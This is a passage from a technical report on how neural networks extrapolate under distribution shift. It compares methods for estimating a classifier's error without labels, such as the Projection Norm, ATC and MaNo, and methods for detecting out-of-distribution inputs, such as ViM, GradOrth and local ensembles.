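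A small, six-layer version of GPT-2 behaved the same way on tasks with d = 20 and r = 5. Its error matched the formula when the model was trained on one subspace. When the model was trained on two, its error fell to nearly zero at every angle if the prompts were long enough. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions. A model trained only on multiples of one cosine function failed on mixtures of three, but one trained on multiples of each of the three separately could also predict their mixtures.

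Kwon and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can make the single-subspace model handle both subspaces, and everything between them, by adding a matrix of rank r to its weights.

Shifts in the inputs increased the error much more. In another experiment, the training inputs had variance of about 1 in r directions and a small variance ε in the others, and the test inputs came from a subspace rotated by an angle θ. The error includes a term of about r sin²θ/ε². With r = 5, θ = 30° and ε = 0.01, this is about 12,600. The trained model divides each direction by its training variance, so it multiplies any signal in the new directions by up to 1/ε. The number and this explanation are the author's own. A minimum-norm interpolator, by contrast, gives zero weight to directions with no training variance.

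### Deep networks drift towards a constant

In the linear model, adding an off-span vector to an input does not change the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of deep networks usually do change on unfamiliar inputs, moving towards the constant prediction that minimises the training loss. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

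The experiments covered eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, drawings of ImageNet objects and product reviews. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the best constant prediction. Networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty gave larger uncertainties on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect is not simply that all outputs shrink.

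The explanation applies the geometry of the linear theory inside the network. Each layer multiplies a vector of features by a weight matrix, which removes any component orthogonal to the matrix's rows. In the later layers, the features of unfamiliar images had a smaller share of their length in the main directions of the next weight matrix, so less signal passed through and the constant bias terms dominated the output. When Kang and colleagues replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the best constant.

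Kang and colleagues found exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered deliberately to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary images and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur moved the predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

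Drifting towards a constant can be useful if that constant leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 if correct, −4 if wrong and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, which makes abstaining the preferred choice. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more often, although it had never trained on noisy images.

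### The assumption that fails

The output of each weight matrix is still unaffected by off-span components of its input. However, the two-block example assumes that the shift adds new components to the inputs and leaves the old ones unchanged, and this assumption fails here. In a deep network, the features are nonlinear functions of the image, so a corruption can add components outside the relevant subspace and also shrink those inside it, which changes the outputs.

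This can happen even in a model that is linear in its parameters. Suppose every feature vector has length 1, as with the squared-exponential kernel. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths inside and outside the training span then add up to 1, so a larger off-span component always means a smaller in-span one. With one training input of response y₁, the prediction at a distance γ is 0.37y₁, and at a distance of 2γ it is 0.02y₁. As inputs become less familiar, the output returns to zero. (The argument and the numbers are the author's own.)

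The outputs can therefore show that an input is unfamiliar, but they do not determine the error, because the ground truth outside the training span is unknown.

### Extremely distant inputs

Older results seem to contradict the drift towards a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks become linear functions far from the data along any straight line from the origin. Their logits can then grow without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. Kang and colleagues claim the drift only for high-dimensional inputs. Many of their networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the features, but these layers alone cannot explain the drift, because networks without them showed similar trends.

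The shifts also differ in kind, because moving along a straight line multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, whereas corrupted photographs keep their pixel values in the normal range. In the linear model, any multiple of a training input, however large, stays inside the training span, so being far from the training data is different from having a component outside that span.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses the neural tangent kernel to prove that the outputs of a fully trained network with at least one normalisation layer stay bounded at any distance from the data, whatever the training set. In small experiments, the outputs of standard networks "explode" outside the training region, and including one normalisation layer prevents this.

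*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a stronger result for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. It assumes that, for inputs far from the training distribution, the model's attention weights are almost the same for every training example. All such inputs then receive the same prediction. The accuracy on them is the fraction that belong to the predicted class, which could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing the model's outputs.

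## Predicting a network's error without labels: outputs against parameter distance

The task is to estimate a trained classifier's error rate on a batch of unlabelled inputs from a new distribution. We usually also have the training data and a labelled validation set from the training distribution.

Some methods estimate the error rate itself, and researchers judge them by their mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true error rates. Other methods return a score in arbitrary units, so researchers check how well the score tracks the true error across many shifted test sets with known labels. R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between score and error, and the rank correlation ρ measures only how well the score orders the test sets by true error.

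### Predictors based on outputs

| Predictor | Calculation on the test inputs |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the largest softmax probability |
| Average entropy | mean of −Σ pₖ log pₖ over the softmax probabilities |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of inputs whose confidence is below a threshold |
| Agreement | share of inputs to which two separately trained classifiers give the same class |

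ATC, which Garg and colleagues proposed, uses the validation set to choose a confidence threshold. If the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 validation images wrong, the threshold is set so that 80 validation images have confidence below it. If 250 of 1,000 test images fall below the same threshold, the estimated test error is 25%. Negative entropy can replace confidence as the score. ATC uses only the order of the scores, so overconfidence that affects both sets equally doesn't change the estimate.

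Average confidence is more fragile. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why it tends to underestimate error. Suppose we measure the mismatch between an output and a class label as one minus the probability the model gave that class. The error estimate, one minus the average confidence, is then the average mismatch between the outputs and the model's own predictions, and no other set of labels gives a lower average.

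Estimating error from average confidence does not account for skew in the predicted classes. Suppose half of the images are dogs and half are cats, and a model classifies 80% of them as dogs, with 95% confidence in every prediction. At least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, but the estimated error is 5%.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) instead matches the outputs to labels in the proportions of the validation set, keeping the total distance between outputs and labels as small as possible. If that set is half dogs, 30% of the outputs have to be matched to a class the network did not predict, and the estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 95% = 32%. (This example was made up for this report.) A variant, COTT, counts the matches whose distance exceeds a threshold, much as ATC does. COT and COTT both assume that the class proportions have not changed.

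### The Projection Norm for neural networks

For a classifier that someone has fine-tuned from a pretrained network θ₀, the Projection Norm works as follows:

1. Use the classifier to give each of the m test inputs a pseudo-label, the class with the highest logit.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of θ₀ on the pseudo-labelled test inputs for T steps.
3. Fine-tune another copy of θ₀ for T steps on m labelled training examples. This is the reference model.
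4. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the two resulting parameter vectors.

A larger distance predicts a higher error. By default, T is 1,000 and m is 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the original classifier worked as well as the reference model, so step 3 is optional.

Unlike the linear Projection Norm, this version retrains on predicted classes instead of raw outputs and stops after a fixed number of steps. In both versions, the retrained model should recover less of the original model when the test inputs have less in common with the training inputs.

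### The results in 2022

Yu and colleagues tested three image networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two language models on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average R².

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.505 |
| Average entropy | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.516 |
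| Agreement | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
| ATC | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |

Most of the improvement came from the hardest test sets. All methods did well when the true error was below 40%, but average confidence and ATC often underestimated larger errors. The Projection Norm remained accurate at error rates near 90%.

Output-based methods sometimes predicted error better than parameter distance did. For the VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, ATC had an R² of 0.931, against 0.891 for parameter distance. On MNLI, entropy had a slightly higher average rank correlation (0.734 against 0.727).

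The VGG11 result depended heavily on the settings. In another experiment, which used 500 steps of retraining, R² for the same network was 0.982. The difference between the two R² values is larger than most gaps between methods in the table, so a fair comparison requires choosing the settings before anyone looks at the test labels.

### Small test sets, label shift and adversarial images

The Projection Norm needs enough test inputs for the retrained network to learn something general. On CIFAR-100, its R² was 0.972 with 5,000 test images, 0.903 with 500 and 0.466 with 100.

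To test label shift, Yu and colleagues ranked the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by error rate and split the ordinary test images into five sets of 20 classes. The Projection Norm typically overestimated the error on these sets and did worse than the existing methods. This is probably because a network retrained on 20 classes ends up far from one trained on 100, even if those 20 are easy.

Output-based methods can also go wrong under label shift, though thresholding the confidence helps. In one comparison in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), where the test sets contained only the two rarest classes, estimates from average confidence were off by 15.1 percentage points on average, and those from ATC, which uses a threshold, by 3.2.

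The hardest test used adversarial images. Yu and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 test image slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, and used the corrupted datasets to convert each method's score into an error rate. With the largest alterations, the true error was 100%, but the Projection Norm predicted 28.1% and the other methods predicted less than 0%. The attack had made the classifier's outputs more confident than they were on clean images. Yu and colleagues count the Projection Norm's result as a relative success, but it would still badly mislead a user who relied on it.

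### What uncorrelated residuals can mean

For one network on CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line from each score to the error rate and compared the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted error rates. The existing methods included rotation prediction, which tests how well a network recognises the angle of a rotated image, and their residuals correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.98. The Projection Norm's residuals correlated with theirs at only −0.19 to 0.05. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the Projection Norm's access to information orthogonal to the training data.

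The residuals could look like this for other reasons. One is curvature, because a straight line leaves residuals whenever the true relation is curved. Suppose the error rates e of the test sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three scores equal e², e³ and √e. (The example is the author's own.)

| Score | Rank correlation with error | R² | Correlation of residuals with those of e² |
|---|---|---|---|
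| e² | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| e³ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| √e | 1 | 0.96 | −0.81 |

Each score determines the error exactly, so none contains information that the others lack. Their residuals still range from almost identical to nearly opposite.

The real data show signs of curvature. Average confidence and ATC both underestimated the largest errors. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlations of confidence, entropy and ATC were 0.987 to 0.989, almost the same as the Projection Norm's 0.991, although the R² values differed more. On CIFAR-100, the Projection Norm also ranked the test sets better (0.992 against at most 0.981), so curvature may not fully explain its advantage.

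Chance is another possible reason. The Projection Norm explained 97.8% of the variance in this experiment. If the remaining 2.2% is mostly random variation from retraining, it will not correlate with anything. Averaging the Projection Norm with ATC raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982.

A control experiment also counts against the off-span explanation. Yu and colleagues repeated the method with the true test labels in place of the pseudo-labels. In the linear model, this retraining ends at P̃θ*. Under the corrected assumptions of Proposition 4.4, including orthogonal minor directions, the distance from θ̂ to P̃θ* is exactly √2 times the linear Projection Norm. Multiplying every score by √2 does not change R², so true labels should work equally well. (This derivation is the author's own.)

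On CIFAR-10 they worked much worse:

| Network | R² with pseudo-labels | R² with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.980 | 0.833 |
| ResNet50 | 0.972 | 0.813 |
| VGG11 | 0.982 | 0.870 |

Part of the method's success must therefore come from the pseudo-labels, which are outputs of the original model. For example, a failing classifier may give the same wrong class to many different images, which would change what the retrained network learns.

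### MaNo: better results from the outputs alone

The strongest evidence for predicting error from outputs comes from *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024). Its method, MaNo, uses only normalised logits and needs no retraining.

Its rationale starts from the last layer, which multiplies a feature vector z by a weight vector ωₖ for each class. The distance from z to the plane where the logit of class k is zero is |ωₖ·z|/‖ωₖ‖, so a logit of larger magnitude means a greater distance from that boundary. Xie and colleagues assume low-density separation, meaning that a good decision boundary runs through regions with few inputs. If this holds, most inputs lie far from the boundaries, and the ones near them are more likely to be misclassified. Distance stops being a reliable guide to error if a shift moves a dense cluster of inputs onto or across a boundary.

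MaNo converts the logits of N test inputs into probabilities over K classes and calculates

score = ((1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ⁴)^(1/4).

The fourth power gives most weight to confident predictions: a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.66 to the sum, but 0.5 contributes only 0.06.

The softmax usually converts logits to probabilities. Because exponentials amplify errors in the logits, MaNo replaces exp(q) with 1 + q + q²/2 when a measure of the model's overall confidence on the test set falls below a fixed threshold. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, the replacement lowers the largest probability from over 99% to roughly three quarters.

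Xie and colleagues compared MaNo with 11 other methods on 12 benchmarks, using three networks on each. The table gives average R² values, recalculated from the scores for individual networks because some of the printed averages do not match those scores.

| Shift | Benchmark | Average confidence | Projection Norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions | CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
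| | CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| | TinyImageNet | 0.699 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| | ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| New subtypes of the classes | Entity-13 | 0.818 | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| | Entity-30 | 0.782 | 0.949 | 0.989 |
| | Living-17 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| | Nonliving-26 | 0.848 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Natural shifts | PACS | 0.437 | 0.293 | 0.891 |
| | Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.135 | 0.855 |
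| | DomainNet | 0.671 | 0.267 | 0.902 |
| | RR1-WILDS | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.977 |

MaNo scored higher than the Projection Norm on all 12. On the four natural shifts, such as from photographs to sketches or between batches of microscope images, even average confidence did better than the Projection Norm.

On TinyImageNet, average entropy predicted the error with an R² of only 0.65, against 0.98 for MaNo. Both scores used the same probabilities, because MaNo's rule selected the ordinary softmax for synthetic corruptions. Xie and colleagues also prove that MaNo's score is a decreasing function of another kind of average entropy. The probabilities therefore contained the information needed to predict the error, but the usual entropy formula captured it poorly.

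### Later comparisons

In 2022, Baek and colleagues used their finding about agreement to build an estimator that performed about as well as the Projection Norm. It fits a line relating the agreement between pairs of networks on the original data to their agreement on the shifted data, then uses that line to estimate each network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a version of this method had an R² of 0.974, against 0.973 for the Projection Norm.

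The agreement method needs several networks, but checkpoints from a single training run can be enough. Users can check without labels whether agreement follows a line. Agreement did not follow a line on tissue images from new hospitals or photographs from new wildlife cameras, and the estimates there were off by about five percentage points.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They left out the Projection Norm because it requires extra training. Each method had to rank many networks, often of different designs, on the same shifted dataset, whereas the earlier studies mostly examined which shifts are hardest for a given network.

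ATC and agreement had the highest average rank correlations, 0.68 and 0.67, while COTT averaged 0.59 and MaNo only 0.34. The author calculated these averages from the published table. Typical confidence can differ greatly between networks of different designs. MaNo does not correct for this, while ATC sets a separate threshold for each network using labelled validation data.

Most methods worked on synthetic corruptions and failed on many natural shifts. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, the models had learned to associate blond hair with women, and they confidently classified blond men as not blond. COTT's rank correlation there was −0.83, so it tended to rank worse models higher. The test set contained only blond men, so a model that predicted "not blond" as often as in the validation data seemed to have the right class proportions.

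Yu, Li and colleagues also warn about R². In one of their tests, MaNo had an R² of 0.91 but a rank correlation of only 0.48, because a few very inaccurate models determined the slope of the line.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that estimate the error rate directly. It includes a version of Projection Norm adapted to return an error rate, but not MaNo. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

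| Method | Average of 18 benchmarks | CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | Satellite images (FMoW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| Agreement | 14.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| ATC with entropy | 8.5 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| Projection Norm | 10.5 | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| COT | 7.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Li and colleagues propose FRAP, which combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on a large and varied collection of images and captions, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. CLIP can supply knowledge about the new inputs that was missing from the classifier's training data. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

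No method is best at every task. FRAP and COTT give the best average estimates of the error rate, ATC and agreement are best at ranking different networks, and MaNo has the best results for ranking shifts with one network. The Projection Norm is still strong on CIFAR corruptions, the kind of shift Yu and colleagues used when they introduced it. On the synthetic CIFAR-10 shifts, it was the most accurate method that did not use an outside model.

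### Why outputs can be enough

These results are consistent with the linear argument, which shows only that a shift can raise the error without changing the outputs. Many real shifts change both the error and the outputs.

The two-block example shows how this helps a predictor. As noted earlier, its outputs shrink as σ grows if a preprocessing step rescales every input to the same length. The table sets their size beside the error rate for two ground truths. (The calculation is the author's own.)

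| σ | Typical size of outputs relative to σ = 0 | Error rate, θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀ | Error rate, θ* = e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 39% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 43% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 47% | 34% |

If the ground truth is e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, each output size corresponds to exactly one error rate. Someone with labels for a few values of σ could plot the curve of error against output size, then use it to predict the error at other values of σ from the outputs alone. If the ground truth is e₁, the outputs are the same but this curve is wrong. The labels used to draw the curve supplied information about the ground truth that the outputs lack.

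Benchmarks that report R² work the same way, because they fit a line relating scores to the true error rates of shifted test sets. Such a line can also hold for similar shifts. Xie and colleagues fitted one on corrupted ImageNet images and applied it to a newer set of photographs with ten other types of corruption. MaNo's scores followed the same line on both sets, while average confidence scores formed two separate trends.

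Other estimators assume something about the shift instead of learning a line. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when the assumption is wrong, using a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They simulated a real fall in customer activity, a database fault that wrongly recorded zero activity for half of the customers, and both together.

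They then estimated the model's F1 score, which measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, in two ways. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled customers who resemble the current ones, so it assumes that the customers have changed. Their form of optimal transport matches current records to labelled ones and keeps the old labels, so it assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

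| Shift | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the shift it assumes, but for the other shift, and for both shifts together, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

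## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from features and from logits

A detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, has to judge each input separately, whereas an estimate of a classifier's error rate can use a whole test set. The detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Most benchmarks use images of classes absent from training as OOD inputs. This goes beyond covariate shift, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for these images.

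### Where the last layer loses information

The last layer of a classifier turns a feature vector x into logits Wᵀx + b, where W has one column of weights per class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, consider two sets of feature directions that matter for detection:

- The null space of the output weights contains the directions v with Wᵀv = 0. Adding such a vector to the features changes no logit.
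- The minor feature directions are those in which the training features hardly vary. The component of x in these directions is its residual.

A small example, constructed for this report, shows that the two sets can differ. Suppose there are four features and two classes, and the training features vary only in the first two coordinates.

```
Wᵀ = [ 1  0  0  0 ]
     [ 0  0  1  0 ]
```

| Coordinate | Training features vary? | Does a change alter the logits? | Does a change alter the residual? |
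|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | hardly | yes | yes |
| 4 | hardly | no | yes |

The null space consists of coordinates 2 and 4, and the minor directions are coordinates 3 and 4. A change in coordinate 4 therefore affects the residual but not the logits. An unusual value in coordinate 2 affects neither the residual nor the logits.

Coordinates like the third cannot occur in the linear model of the earlier sections, because gradient descent starting from zero gives no weight to directions missing from the training data. They can occur in a real network because the output weights start at random values and the features change during training.

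The size of the null space also depends on the number of classes. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which Wang and colleagues tested, has 768 features and 1,000 classes. Its logits generally determine the whole feature vector, so there is generally no null space, but the method still treats 256 directions as minor. Their other main network, BiT, has 2,048 features for the same 1,000 classes, which leaves a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions.

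Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that fooled a classifier by altering images drastically while keeping the change in their features almost entirely inside the null space. The altered images looked like none of the training images, but the classifier remained confident.

### ViM: turning the residual into a logit

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) combines the residual with the logits:

1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the logits become Wᵀx, without the constant b.
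2. Find the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the rows of X are now training features. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the major directions. The remaining ones form the columns of a matrix R, and the residual of x is RRᵀx.
3. Compute a "virtual" logit l₀ = α‖RRᵀx‖. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length.
4. Add l₀ to the real logits and apply the softmax. The score is the probability of the virtual class:

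exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)).

For example, if the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual length is 5, α is 2. Suppose two images both have logits 8, 5 and 2, so the classifier is 95% confident in each. If their residual lengths are 3 and 5, the virtual logits are 6 and 10, and the ViM scores are 0.11 and 0.88. A threshold between these values flags only the second image. (The numbers are the author's own.)

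ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖RRᵀx‖ − ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ).

The energy score, an older detector, uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits and flags inputs with small logits as possibly unfamiliar. ViM adds a score computed from the features to one computed from the logits.

The table gives AUROC in percent for BiT, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| OOD images | Average residual length | Largest softmax probability | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
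|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 4.65 | 87.9 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-O (selected to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Texture | 8.16 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |

ViM averaged 90.9%, and the best of the eight other methods, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 86.6%. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of features in the training data.

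On iNaturalist, two other methods beat ViM, scoring 93.0% and 91.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residuals there were too small to help much. But average residual length is only part of the explanation. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O have nearly the same average, yet ViM improved on the energy score by 7 points on one and 20 on the other.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a practical threshold. ViM accepted 62% of the OOD images in ImageNet-O at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images (FPR95).

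ViM's advantage was smaller on ViT-B/16, where it averaged 96.2%, compared with 96.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 94.9% for the energy score. This is consistent with the logits losing less information in that network, but the network had also been pretrained on many more classes. On four other networks, ViM led the next best method by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### Projecting gradients and perturbing residuals

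*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights instead of the features alone. As in the linear model, training updates to these weights stay in the span of the training features. GradOrth finds the major directions of that span from a small sample, ten images per class for ImageNet. For each new input, it computes the gradient that would push the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. It then projects this gradient onto the major directions and marks the input as OOD if the projection is short.

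This score has a simple form. The gradient is the outer product of p − u and x, where p contains the softmax probabilities and u the equal ones. If P projects onto the major feature directions, the score is

‖p − u‖ · ‖Px‖.

It is low if the classifier is unsure or if the features are small in the major directions. The residual does not appear in it. In the four-coordinate example, the feature vectors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 10) both score 1.2, although the second is at an angle of 77° to the major directions. (The derivation and the example are the author's own.)

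Behpour and colleagues' score measures length, although they describe a large angle as the sign of an OOD input. The score can work well when unfamiliar inputs have smaller components in the major directions, a pattern that Kang and colleagues observed in deep networks.

With ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 18.6% on four OOD datasets, against 22.7% for the next best method. GradNorm, which uses the whole gradient, had 40.3%. GradNorm also measures length differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection. GradOrth's advantage disappeared in a harder test, detecting CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 76.9%, against 77.1% for the largest softmax probability.

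The opposite approach keeps the residual and discards the rest. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, randomly rotate and rescale the residual and use the distance it moves as the score. Despite the comparison with gradient methods in the paper, this requires no gradients. If the random rotation favours no direction and all the scaling factors have the same distribution, the average squared distance after one step is a constant times the squared residual length. The method is then a noisy version of the residual score. (This derivation is the author's own.)

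On images of skin diseases, the paper reports an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero after one random step. Without that step, it reports an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42%. The last two figures cannot both be right, because an FPR95 of 42% limits the AUROC to 97.9%. The paper also reports that the method outperforms three others on ImageNet, but those three do not include ViM or the plain residual score. These results therefore do not show that the random perturbation improves on the residual.

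### Parameter directions that training leaves undetermined

The methods so far examine the last layer. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) looks for undetermined directions among all the parameters of a network. The method starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss is nearly flat along the Hessian's eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so small parameter changes in those directions barely affect the fit to the training data.

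If the columns of U are these flat directions and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to the parameters, the score is

‖Uᵀg(x)‖.

Madras and colleagues prove that this quantity is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under random perturbations of the parameters along the flat directions. They treat the prediction as linear in the perturbation. In the linear model, the Hessian is proportional to XᵀX and g(x) = x, so using the directions with eigenvalue zero gives ‖(I − P)x‖, which is the square root of the average-case variance up to a constant factor.

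*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows a related result for networks whose gradients change during training. Each update can change a prediction only through the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in the span of the training gradients.

On four small tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues compared the score with the actual disagreement among 20 networks trained from different random starts, and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. They also added features that were each a combination of two others in the training data. They then broke this relation in some test inputs, and the score detected those inputs better than distance to the nearest familiar example did.

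Photographs of celebrities were harder. In training, a label such as "male" always agreed with an attribute such as "wearing eyeglasses", but in testing the two disagreed half of the time. The classifiers were wrong on at least 90% of the inputs where the label and attribute disagreed. The table gives the AUROC for detecting those inputs. The loss version of the score uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction, and is the lowest score across all possible labels.

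| Label and attribute | Softmax confidence | Local ensemble, prediction version | Local ensemble, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 74% | 36% | 77% |
| Male, hat | 68% | 54% | 68% |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| Attractive, hat | 43% | 58% | 46% |

Neither version worked well on all four tasks, and a user would not know in advance which to choose.

The method also needs a lot of memory, because each stored eigenvector is as large as the network. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses the eigenvectors with a random projection that approximately preserves the lengths used to compute the score, so many more of them fit in the memory taken up by three copies of the network. For a network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits (MNIST) rose from 80% to 94%.

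In the reverse direction, from digits to clothing, it was 26%, far below chance, while an ensemble of separately trained networks reached 94%. On ImageNet classes held out from training, it ranged from 37% for odometers to 83% for volcanoes.

One possible reason for such failures is that the score depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. The single-neuron network described earlier has a zero gradient for every negative input, so its score there is zero even if all the training inputs were positive. (This explanation is the author's own.)

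Small perturbations also cover only part of what the training data leave undetermined. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) illustrates that in linear models, parameter vectors that agree on the training inputs form a linear subspace. In deep networks, the flat directions change as the parameters move, and following them allows much larger moves. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) did this in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* by alternating small steps along flat directions with training steps that restored the original outputs.

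They applied this to a small network that had to remember three binary values. The networks they reached still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy, but one became less robust to disturbances and another lost its memory during long waits. A score based on a single point in parameter space may miss such differences.

### When feature-based scores win

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores, 11 computed from logits or probabilities and 11 from features. They trained the convolutional network VGG-13 from scratch with three methods and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The training data came from four image collections with 10 to 200 classes.

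They used the image model CLIP to sort OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by similarity to the training data. For each combination, they ranked the scores by how many failures a user relying on each score would accept, averaged over possible thresholds, and identified the scores statistically tied with the best. The table lists the scores that were most often best or tied with the best.

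| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar inputs | probability-based scores | probability-based scores |
| Near OOD | energy, largest logit | mixed, including ViM, largest logit and reconstruction error |
| Middle OOD | similarity to class means, distance to decision boundaries, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | similarity to class means, distance to decision boundaries, similarity to nearest neighbours | residual, ViM and pNML, a score based on probabilities |

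Reconstruction error measures how much of the feature vector is lost when one keeps only the major directions, sometimes after a nonlinear transformation, so it is closely related to the residual.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the rankings to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean and the class means align with the output weights. VGG-13 was close to this state and the transformers were not. If the collapse were complete, the null space and the minor directions would coincide, apart from the overall mean. (This last point is the author's own.)

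The rankings also depend on how one prepares the features. Discarding the minor directions improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. These directions can contain noise as well as signs of unfamiliarity, and the Mahalanobis distance weights them heavily because it divides by the training variance. Wang and colleagues found that the distance's average AUROC on BiT fell from 87% to 56% when they added features from earlier layers.

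Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to use measures of neural collapse alone to predict which detection scores would work well. They fitted a rule on VGG-13 and applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18, where it selected about eight of the 22 scores. The performance gap between the best selected score and the best overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice.

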